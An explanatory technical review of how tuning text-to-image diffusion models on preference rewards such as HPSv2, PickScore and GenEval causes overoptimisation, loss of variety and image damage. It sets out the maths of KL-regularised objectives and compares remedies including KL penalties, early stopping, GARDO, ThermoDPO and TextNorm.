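Tuning on HPSv2 may have done little harm in that experiment because it raised the score by only 0.005. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) raised FLUX.1-dev's score on the later release, HPSv2.1, much further. They trained the model for 300 steps with each of two reinforcement learning methods, Flow-GRPO and the similar DanceGRPO.

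| Score | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.42 | 6.07 | 5.89 |
| CLIP score | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.283 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 |

The reward rose by 0.05 to 0.06, roughly ten times as much as in Ba and colleagues' run, and the GenEval score fell by more than a fifth. The factor of ten is only a rough guide, because the generators differ and the two releases of HPSv2 may use different scales. It is still a better guide than the number of steps, since 300 steps here changed the generator far more than 3,000 did in the other run.

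The aesthetic score fell when Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev, but rose when Hong and colleagues tuned the small Janus-Pro on HPSv2. Chen and colleagues used a newer aesthetic predictor, which may score images differently from LAION's, and FLUX.1-dev had fewer obvious faults to correct than Janus-Pro.

PickScore and ImageReward barely changed while the generator lost much of its ability to follow prompts. A developer who used either one as the only held-out score would have had no warning of this loss.

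### How much variety the generator loses

Chen and colleagues call one kind of damage preference mode collapse, meaning that the tuned generator settles on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. To measure this diversity loss, they wrote 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- **Faces.** The prompts ask for portraits of people who differ in age, ethnicity, gender and facial features. A face-recognition network turns each face into an embedding, and the measure is the average cosine between all pairs of faces.
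- **Style.** The prompts name 27 art styles, such as Rococo. For each generated picture, a program finds the most similar painting in a large collection, then estimates how much of the collection the generator could reach in this way. The measure divides this by the same estimate for real paintings.
- **Layout.** The generator makes several pictures from one prompt, such as three boats on a white background. The measure is 1 minus the average overlap between the objects' positions in different pictures.
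- **Tone.** The prompts ask for different levels of saturation, brightness and contrast. The measure adds up the standard deviations of the three.

For faces, a lower number means more variety. For the others, a higher number does.

| Measure | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between faces | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
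| Tone variety | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

After tuning with Flow-GRPO, the generator lost about three quarters of its style coverage and almost 60% of its variety in tone. DanceGRPO reached nearly the same HPSv2.1 score but kept about three times as much style coverage as Flow-GRPO. The loss of variety must therefore depend on the training method or its settings as well as the final reward.

Only the layout measure compares images made from the same prompt. The other three use prompts that specify different things, so they also measure whether the generator follows the prompt. Chen and colleagues show that tuned generators draw nearly the same face for different people and use the same tones when the prompt specifies dark lighting or black and white. Users who write detailed prompts would still run into this problem.

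People noticed the difference. Twenty evaluators compared sets of pictures from five models and chose the set that best showed the requested variety. An even split would give each model 20% of the choices. For tone, they chose the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose the base model 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

The researchers who reported these results were proposing a rival method, and they ran Flow-GRPO with settings that had been stable with PickScore as the reward. Better settings might have preserved more variety. A third existing method, SRPO, ran for only 20 steps and left HPSv2.1 slightly lower than before (0.296). Its style coverage rose to 0.234, but its variety in tone fell to 0.352. Tuning on a preference model therefore does not always make pictures more alike, although SRPO also failed to raise its target score.

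### What the damage looks like

Some of the damage is easy to see and differs by reward. Tuning Janus-Pro on HPSv2 led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. With FLUX.1-dev, tuning on HPSv2.1 made pictures smooth, glossy and often overexposed. Chen and colleagues also show that HPSv2.1 gave a high score to an oily, heavily rendered picture even though the prompt asked for minimalism.

Tuning on GDino or ORM made Janus-Pro produce bare scenes built around the requested object, since an interesting background does little to raise either reward. Ba and colleagues found that tuning on PickScore added detail but distorted colours and styles.

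Other signs appear only after long training, so a clean result early in a run does not rule them out later. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward that scores the compressed representation inside a diffusion generator instead of the finished picture. After long tuning on this reward, they saw style drift and objects that the prompt had not asked for. In a 150-step run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they found no obvious reward hacking, and the held-out PickScore rose along with the reward.

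Duplicated limbs are a less reliable sign of overfitting because generators also produce them before tuning. Hong and colleagues found them under every reward they tried, along with bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head, and they describe such distortions as a universal failure of the rewards. The measurements suggest that tuning mostly failed to remove distortions that were already there.

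On EvalAlign, a benchmark that rates how faithful a picture is to reality, the small Janus-Pro scored 0.764 before tuning, 0.757 when tuned on HPSv2, 0.756 when tuned on ORM and 0.783 when tuned on GDino. These changes are small compared with the visible changes in colour and composition. A developer who finds an extra arm in a tuned model's picture should check how often the base model draws one for the same prompts before attributing it to the reward.

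### The runs side by side

The next table lists the largest or most informative changes in each run. The scores use different scales, so changes are comparable only within the same benchmark or score. The SDXL percentages are win rates against the base model.

| Reward | Base model and length | What rose | What fell | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Janus-Pro-1B, collapsed soon after 1,200 steps | WISE aesthetics 0.379 → 0.612; consistency 0.242 → 0.296 | Detector and ORM scores (shown only as curves) | Hong and colleagues |
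| HPSv2 | Janus-Pro-7B | WISE aesthetics 0.553 → 0.653 | WISE realism 0.547 → 0.475; consistency 0.434 → 0.416 | Hong and colleagues |
| GDino | Janus-Pro-7B | LMM4LMM prompt match 0.542 → 0.557 | WISE realism 0.547 → 0.517 | Hong and colleagues |
| ORM | Janus-Pro-7B | WISE realism 0.547 → 0.580 | EvalAlign faithfulness 0.869 → 0.861 | Hong and colleagues |
| MPS, with DPO | SDXL, up to 10,000 steps | MPS 58.5%; VILA 61.7% | VQAScore 49.3% | Lee and colleagues |
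| VQAScore, with DPO | SDXL, up to 10,000 steps | VQAScore 50.6%; VILA 55.9% | None of the three scores | Lee and colleagues |
| VILA, with DPO | SDXL, up to 10,000 steps | VILA 81.8% | VQAScore 46.4% | Lee and colleagues |
| CLIP | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 3,000 iterations | No final CLIP score given | Aesthetic score 6.29 → 5.18; GenEval 0.69 → 0.13 | Ba and colleagues |
| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 3,000 iterations | PickScore 22.03 → 22.72; aesthetic score 6.56 → 6.92 | GenEval colours 0.80 → 0.74; CLIP score 0.340 → 0.332 | Ba and colleagues |
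| HPSv2 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 3,000 iterations | HPSv2 0.277 → 0.282 | PickScore 22.03 → 22.00 | Ba and colleagues |
| HPSv2.1, with Flow-GRPO | FLUX.1-dev, 300 steps | HPSv2.1 0.310 → 0.367 | GenEval 0.663 → 0.517; style coverage 0.179 → 0.044 | Chen and colleagues |

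## Why maximising one score damages the image

Much of the damage in those runs follows from the training objective itself. Most tuning methods try to raise the average reward without letting the model move too far from the base model. For a prompt c, Jena and colleagues write the objective in a form equivalent to

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

Here p is the tuned model's probability distribution over images x, and E is the average over images drawn from it. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p_base) over the same images. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the tuned model assigns more probability to images that the base model rarely makes. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

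The best possible distribution has a simple form:

p*(x | c) = p_base(x | c) · e^(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the total of p_base · e^(r/β) over all images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of p*, the objective is β log Z(c) − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero when p equals p*, so the objective is highest when p equals p*.

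If one image scores one point higher than another, tuning multiplies the odds of generating it rather than the other by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 55 when β is 0.25.

Direct preference optimisation derives its definition of r from the same formula. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(p*/p_base) + β log Z(c). The last term is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula and does not need to be computed.

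Real training only approximates p*. The KL divergence between the two diffusion models has no closed form, so developers penalise an upper bound computed from the squared differences between the models' noise predictions at each step.

### A reward that is right about most images

Suppose a base model gives a plain image 90% of the time, a vivid one 9% and a flawed one 1%. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but their true quality is 0.5, 0.9 and 0. The formula gives these results for different values of β.

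| β | Plain | Vivid | Flawed | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 84% | 14% | 3% | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 1.81 | 0.14 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 1, the benefit of the extra vivid images slightly outweighs the harm from the extra flawed ones. At β = 0.25, the model produces mostly the flawed image. The mean reward rises from each row of the table to the next, so a developer who looked only at the reward would pick the worst model.

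As 1/β increases, the mean reward changes at a rate exactly equal to the variance of the reward among the images the tuned model currently makes, so it never falls. Mean quality changes at a rate exactly equal to the covariance between quality and reward among those images. Tuning therefore raises mean quality while higher-scoring images tend to be better, and lowers it once they tend to be worse. In the example, the covariance is 0.023 for the base model, 0.004 at β = 1 and −0.13 at β = 0.5. Checking a reward on the base model's images measures only the first of these values.

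### What happens without the penalty

When β is zero, only the average reward counts. The average can't exceed the highest possible reward, and it equals that reward only if every image earns it, so the optimum puts all the probability on the top-scoring images. Jena and colleagues proved this for any reward and describe the result as a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability at one point. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is also optimal.

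The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution, which a real generator can't. In experiments, Jena and colleagues still saw severe collapse when they tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

They conclude that reward hacking is not due to flaws in the rewards. This is true in their sense of the term, a loss of diversity. If the top-scoring image in the example had a quality of 1, mean quality would rise to 1, but the generator would still make only one picture for the prompt. Whether quality falls, however, depends on the reward's errors.

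The proof also explains why one remedy failed. DRaFT randomly switched off more than 95% of the reward network during tuning, but the generator still collapsed. The average of the reward over these random choices is still a fixed function with its own top-scoring image.

### Missing qualities and unfamiliar images

The covariance rule also applies to any quality that the reward leaves out. If the quality is uncorrelated with the reward, its average stays the same under p*. Leaving it out therefore lowers its average only if high-scoring images tend to have less of it.

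Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, measured a conflict between ImageReward and skin-tone balance in Stable Diffusion 2. They sorted generated people into four skin-tone groups and calculated the distance from an even split, which is 0 when the groups are equal and 0.87 when everyone is in one group. Tuning on ImageReward raised the ImageReward score from 0.273 to 0.783 but also increased the distance from 0.567 to 0.659. Tuning for an even split reduced the distance to 0.479 but lowered the ImageReward score to 0.093.

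ImageReward scores one image at a time, so it could not have detected the loss of variety across images. Other qualities that it doesn't target can still improve. In the same run, an object detector's confidence that the requested objects were present rose slightly, from 0.098 to 0.114.

A reward can also measure the right quality but score images inaccurately when they differ from its training images, as Ma and colleagues' test on newer images showed. Tuning creates this problem even if the reward starts out accurate, because the generator's images change while the reward stays fixed.

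### How optimisation finds the errors

When the base model in the example generates two images of different kinds, the reward ranks them correctly 89% of the time, because nearly all such pairs are a plain image and a vivid one. After the model is tuned at β = 0.25, the same reward ranks only about 2% of such pairs correctly, because most of them now include a flawed image.

A flawed image's rarity in the base model gives only limited protection. If the base model made the image once in a million samples, the image would still have about 20% of the probability at β = 0.1. A developer who inspected a thousand of the base model's images would almost certainly not have seen it.

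Random errors in the score also cause problems, even if they average out to zero over all images. Among images of equal quality, the one with the highest score is the one whose score is most overestimated, so selecting harder for high scores also selects harder for overestimates.

### Trivial differences at full size

GRPO, the method behind Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, can add to the damage because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.270, 0.271, 0.272 and 0.273 therefore produce the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

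*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an illusory advantage. Preference models often give nearly equal scores to similar images from one prompt, and the remaining differences may be noise or a slight bias towards strong colours. But the gradient contains a factor of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Here σ is about 0.0011 for the first group and 0.11 for the second, so a gap of 0.001 counts a hundred times as much in the first.

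The division changes how much each prompt counts, but not which images within a group the training favours. A prompt whose images all get nearly the same reward therefore has as much influence as one where a single image scores clearly higher than the rest.

When Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, colours became oversaturated from about step 160 while the reward kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark, but more slowly. Wang and colleagues suspect that HPSv2 failed sooner because its scores lie closer together, but two rewards are too few to confirm this.

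Their replacement uses a vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, to compare every pair of images in a group of eight. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In one run in the table, they instead converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image meets specific points in its prompt.

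| FLUX.1-dev tuned on | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO has the best result in every column. Its largest gains over UnifiedReward on UniGenBench are in writing text (34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (32.1 to 44.1).

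Most of this improvement probably came from the new judge. Converting the same scores into win rates raised the UniGenBench score by 0.7 points, and switching to UnifiedReward-Think added another 5.1. But Wang and colleagues report that the conversion alone visibly reduced the dark style.

Pairwise comparison still divides by the standard deviation. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the images are. Pairwise comparison may still help because one image with an extreme score can no longer dominate its group, and a judge that gives inconsistent answers about near-identical images does not push the generator in a consistent direction.

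In a more direct test, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, remove the division by each group's spread, which they prove makes the advantage a biased estimate when groups are large. They raise each image's difference from the group mean to a power above 1, then scale the advantages by the spread across the whole batch. With a power of 2, a difference 100 times smaller counts 10,000 times less.

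With the same rewards, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 on GenEval after this training and 0.54 after DanceGRPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 the scores were closer, at 0.53 and 0.51. The two methods differ in both the power and the division, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Results from language models are mixed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward without the division. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested the division on a set of opinion questions. It found no clear difference with two answers per group, and slightly worse results with the division when there were four. With two answers, the division always gives +1 and −1, regardless of the size of the gap between their rewards.

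*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of language agents, describes the most extreme case. When every attempt at a task fails, a tiny added bonus is the only thing that makes the rewards in the group differ, and dividing by the spread of those rewards makes the bonus count as much as a full-sized reward difference.

The magnification is therefore a mathematical fact, but that it damages images is a hypothesis with some experimental support. The magnification can't be the only cause, because Jena and colleagues also saw collapse with DRaFT, which uses no such groups.

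### Leaving the range of natural images

In the ideal solution p*, an image that the base model cannot make keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. In practice, tuning can violate this limit. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao et al., 2026) argues that flow models do violate it, and that this is a root cause of reward hacking.

Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Researchers often picture them as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all these arrangements. A trained flow model maps each noise image to a point on or near this surface. Tuning changes the network's weights, which moves these points and may push some away from the surface.

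Han and colleagues prove that if an update pushes an end point partly at right angles to the surface, every sufficiently small step of that update leaves the surface. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point that moves 0.01 along the circle departs from the tangent line by only about 0.00005, and this gap shrinks with the square of the distance moved. If a step also pushes the point outward in proportion to the step's length, that push exceeds the gap once the step is small enough, so the point leaves the circle.

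The theorem doesn't show that preference training produces such a push. For FlowDPO, the counterpart of Diffusion-DPO for flow models, the paper's explanation is informal. FlowDPO's loss also falls when the model gets worse at predicting the rejected image, which pushes the model away from that image without giving it a valid one to move towards.

Their remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term to the loss:

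loss = τ · log(1 + e^((Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ) + e^(ℓ_w/τ))

Δ_w and Δ_l are the changes in prediction error relative to the base model for the preferred and rejected images, ℓ_w is the current error on the preferred image, and τ is a temperature. Without the last term, this is FlowDPO up to scaling.

Suppose that τ is 1 and the model's error rises by 1 on the preferred image and by 5 on the rejected one. The FlowDPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the model has become worse at both images. The ThermoDPO loss instead rises from 1.55 to 2.13 if the error on the preferred image goes from 1 to 2. The version that Han and colleagues tested gives the extra term more weight near the finished image.

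They first tried it on an artificial three-dimensional surface, where they could measure the drift. Two bumps on the surface were preferred and a dip was not. They tuned a small flow model for 10,000 steps and drew 10,000 points from it. In FlowDPO, a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains only on the preferred examples.

| Method | In a preferred region | On the surface | Both |
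|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with a KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with RFT | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

With β = 1, FlowDPO moved 92% of its points to the preferred side, but none of them were on the surface. A higher β or a KL penalty kept most points on the surface but lost much of the preference gain.

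Han and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for correctly written text. FlowDPO and ThermoDPO both used β = 100.

| Method | Text accuracy (the target) | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| RFT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
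| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO rendered text more accurately but did worse on every other score. ThermoDPO improved all four scores, by 16.0% on average, but that average includes text accuracy, which it was trained to improve. On the three held-out scores, RFT, which simply trains on the preferred images, gained about 9% and ThermoDPO about 5.5%. RFT was therefore the better choice for general quality, and ThermoDPO was better for text. In a comparison on 30 prompts, people generally preferred ThermoDPO's visual quality.

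The second experiment shows damage but can't show that drift caused it, because nobody knows the exact shape of the surface of natural images. A generator could produce similar scores by making more of the bad pictures already within its range, as in the three-image example.

Drift may also be harder to notice with some rewards. A reward that scores only the text in an image doesn't measure the rest of the picture, so damage there soon becomes visible. Han and colleagues suggest that PickScore, which scores the whole image, can hide drift because the pictures still look good. They also accept that moving outside the base model's range can help when the base model is weak.

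### Whether the reward's gradient makes things worse

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues hypothesise that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking. This is plausible because these methods follow the changes that raise a score fastest, which can include fine patterns that no person would consider an improvement. A policy-gradient method, by contrast, can reinforce only what appears in the images that the generator makes.

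Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods and 1.5 million prompts. ReFL, a gradient method, reached an ImageReward score of 1.290, compared with 0.845 for their own policy-gradient method and 0.170 for the base model. But when people compared images for 400 prompts, they ranked the policy-gradient method first and ReFL fourth. ReFL's pictures had too much detail and fine-grained noise.

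ReFL had also pushed the reward much further, and any method might do more damage at that level. DRaFT is a fairer comparison, because it reached 0.818 and people still ranked it third, behind the policy-gradient method. But DRaFT also used much smaller batches because it needs so much memory, and the policy-gradient method mixed in the original training objective to limit overoptimisation.

In theory, both kinds of method have the same target p* when the reward and β are the same, so any difference in results would have to come from the path or speed of training. A better test would be to tune one base model with both methods, stop each at the same reward, and ask people to compare the pictures.

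## Limiting how far the model follows the score

Stopping the training early is the least demanding restraint, because it needs no new reward and saves computing time. But knowing when to stop is hard, and the average reward doesn't help. In Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 run, the average reward was still rising after colours became oversaturated at about step 160.

### Choosing when to stop

When Kim and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, they saved versions of the model during training and counted how many of each version's images scored higher than the base model's. They kept the earliest version with the highest count. For example, if the count peaked at 76 out of 80 images at step 300 and was still 76 at step 400, they would keep the version from step 300, even if the average reward had risen in between. This rule ignores further gains on images that already beat the base model, and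 those gains may come from errors in the reward.

The rule still relies on the reward used to tune the model, so if that reward gives higher scores to oversaturated images, they count as wins. A held-out score is safer, but a single one can fail to show the damage, as happened with PickScore and ImageReward in Chen and colleagues' runs on FLUX.1-dev. A developer should also track a measure of prompt match and compare the images each saved version makes from the same prompts and starting noise.

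Early stopping also ends useful learning. A generator whose colours start to go wrong at step 160 may still be getting better at rendering text, and stopping there gives up any further improvement.

### Setting the KL penalty

A KL penalty allows the developer to train for longer. *PRDP*, a 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 1.4, shows clearly how much its strength β matters. The method builds on the ideal solution p*. For any two images a and b from the same prompt, p* satisfies

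log(p*(a)/p_base(a)) − log(p*(b)/p_base(b)) = (r(a) − r(b))/β

PRDP trains the generator on pairs of images made from the same prompt. For each image, it measures how much the log-probability has changed from the original model. The difference between the two changes should equal the difference between the images' scores divided by β, and the loss is the squared error. A larger β shrinks this target, so the model is trained to change less. In practice, PRDP uses the probability of the whole sequence of denoising steps instead of the finished image's.

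The experiment used the aesthetic score, which does not depend on the prompt, as the reward. Training ran for 250 rounds on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. HPSv2 and PickScore served as held-out scores. DDPO had no KL penalty.

| Model | Aesthetic score (the reward) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.49 | 0.284 | 0.216 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.263 | 0.199 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.265 | 0.204 |
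| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.279 | 0.220 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.284 | 0.221 |

DDPO and PRDP with β = 0.1 produced similar images whichever animal the prompt named. With β = 10, neither held-out score fell below the base model's, and the aesthetic score was still almost two points higher, though this was less than half of the 4.2-point gain with the weakest penalty.

At β = 1, one held-out score, PickScore, is higher than for the base model, but the other, HPSv2, is lower, so a developer who checked only PickScore would have seen no harm. The test was narrow because it reused the training prompts, relied on automatic scores, and stopped at β = 10. A stronger penalty might have worked better.

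PRDP and DDPO also use clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the model. Both methods were unstable without it, even on the 45 animal prompts. Clipping made both stable on those prompts, but only PRDP was stable on about 100,000 prompts. Clipping doesn't limit how far the model moves over a whole run, so a stable run can still overoptimise.

Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, tested progressively weaker penalties on a consistency model, a generator that needs only about four to eight steps per image. They tuned it by following the reward's gradient through all of its steps. With a strong penalty, human preference for the tuned model was close to what the reward predicted. As they lowered the penalty weight β, both rose, but the prediction rose faster. Human preference peaked at β = 0.0001, then fell while the prediction kept rising. They don't explain how they measured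 human preference for this curve, so its shape is more useful than the exact position of the peak.

They also compared models tuned with and without a penalty. The next table shows the runs with HPSv2 as the reward, scored on 500 prompts from Pick-a-Pic.

| Model | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.18 | 6.01 | 0.254 | 0.023 |
| No penalty | 21.29 | 6.54 | 0.247 | 0.298 |
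| KL penalty | 21.69 | 6.39 | 0.263 | 0.651 |
| Hellinger penalty | 21.70 | 6.35 | 0.266 | 0.610 |

The unpenalised model had the highest aesthetic score but matched its prompts less well than the base model, as measured by CLIP. The KL penalty lowered the aesthetic score by 0.14 points and improved the other three scores. Shekhar and Zhang also tried the Hellinger penalty and two others, which use different measures of the distance between two distributions. All four penalties gave a PickScore between 21.60 and 21.70, so having a penalty mattered more than which one was used.

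### Finding the right strength

A value of β from one project is almost useless in another. Shekhar and Zhang's best values ranged from 0.00005 to 2,000, depending on how they measured distance. *PRDP* used β = 10 for the aesthetic score but 0.00003 or less in its main experiments. Even with the same reward and penalty, the right strength depends on the base model. When Jena and colleagues tuned on PickScore, SDXL made good images with a penalty weight of 10. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1, so a stronger penalty is not always safer.

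Shekhar and Zhang suggest scaling the penalty to about a tenth of the size of the reward. This is only a starting point, because the recommended penalty depends on the general level of the preference model's scores, which is arbitrary.

The developer then has to try several values, each with its own training run. One run took Jena and colleagues 32 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, so comparing five values would take 160 hours.

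The penalty also slows training. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) used DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method, to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score well on GenEval. They used HPSv3 as a held-out score.

| Model | Steps | GenEval (the reward) | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | — | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 |

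The penalised model took three times as many steps to get close to the same reward, but with far less damage. A penalty can therefore be a better compromise than stopping an unpenalised run, although a fair test would include an unpenalised model stopped at 0.90.

HPSv3 also fell between steps 400 and 1,200 under the same KL penalty, so a developer who uses one still has to decide when to stop training.

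### Penalising only doubtful images

A uniform penalty discourages every change, including the improvements the developer wants. A counting test by He and colleagues shows this. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 28% without a penalty, 27% with a penalty of β = 0.01, and 9% with β = 0.04.

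Their method, GARDO, penalises only images whose reward looks suspiciously high. For each image, it calculates

doubt = (share of the batch the image beats on the reward) − (average share it beats on two other scores)

The other two scores are the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Suppose the reward measures how accurately an image shows the requested text. An image that beats 90% of the batch on text, 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward has a doubt of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. If it instead beats 80% on the aesthetic score and 90% on ImageReward, its doubt is 0.05. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of images with the highest doubt. This share grows when a batch's average doubt rises above its recent range and shrinks when the average falls below that range.

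GARDO also updates the penalty's reference model, which starts as the base model. It replaces the reference with the current model whenever the tuned model has moved a set distance, or after 100 training steps at most. This lets the model keep improving, but nothing limits its total distance from the base model. Only the doubt check guards against slow drift, and it can miss errors that the three scores share. If the reward, the aesthetic score and ImageReward all overrate glossy images, the check will assign those images low doubt.

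GARDO also includes a step to preserve variety. It uses embeddings from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, to measure each image's distance from its nearest neighbour among the other images from the same prompt. If an image has a positive advantage, GARDO multiplies the advantage by this distance. For example, if two images both have an advantage of 1 but their distances are 0.05 and 0.30, the more unusual one counts six times as much. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image doesn't benefit from being unusual.

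The next table shows models tuned on GenEval with Flow-GRPO for 2,000 steps. Diversity is the average distance between images from the same prompt.

| Model | GenEval (the reward) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
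| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same reward as the unpenalised model and did much less damage. But the claim by He and colleagues that it prevents reward hacking is too strong for this run, because PickScore and HPSv3 both ended below the base model's values. The uniform penalty raised both scores but left the GenEval reward at 0.81. GARDO therefore suits a developer who needs correct counts and positions, while the uniform penalty is better for general quality. Longer training might have narrowed the GenEval gap, as it did with DiffusionNFT.

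I would put less weight on the aesthetic score and ImageReward when judging GARDO, because it uses both to decide which images to penalise.

The differences were smaller when the reward was text accuracy. After 600 steps, text accuracy was 0.92 with GARDO and 0.86 with the uniform penalty, while HPSv3 was 9.75 and 9.89, respectively. Another 800 steps of GARDO raised text accuracy to 0.96 but lowered GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60 and HPSv3 to 9.51, so training with GARDO also needs a stopping point.

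With DiffusionNFT, GARDO did better than the uniform penalty on both the reward (0.95) and HPSv3 (12.17) in 400 steps. But diversity fell to 14.6, a third below the base model's. The protection GARDO gives a generator therefore depends on the training method used with it.

He and colleagues also tested the much simpler change of not dividing each group's advantages by their standard deviation. This is easy to try, but it can't replace a penalty, since it raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91 in the unpenalised GenEval run.

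### Comparing the image with wrong prompts

All of these restraints leave the reward's errors in place. Another approach is to correct the reward before training on it. Kim and colleagues' TextNorm does this by checking whether an image fits its own prompt better than similar but wrong prompts. If r(x, c) is the score of image x for prompt c, and c₁ to c_m are the wrong prompts, the new score is

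e^(r(x, c)/τ) / (e^(r(x, c)/τ) + e^(r(x, c₁)/τ) + … + e^(r(x, c_m)/τ))

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences between the prompts affect the result. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is high only when the correct prompt stands out from the others.

Kim and colleagues give ImageReward's scores for two images made from the prompt "a deer and an orange".

| Prompt used for scoring | First image | Second image |
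|---|---|---|
| A deer and an orange | 1.750 | 0.377 |
| A deer | −0.028 | 1.097 |
| A deer and two oranges | 0.867 | −0.906 |
| A deer-like orange | 1.454 | 0.125 |
| An orange-like deer | 1.023 | 0.225 |

With τ = 1, the new scores are 0.36 and 0.20. The second image fits "a deer" better than it fits its own prompt, which suggests that the orange is missing or hard to see.

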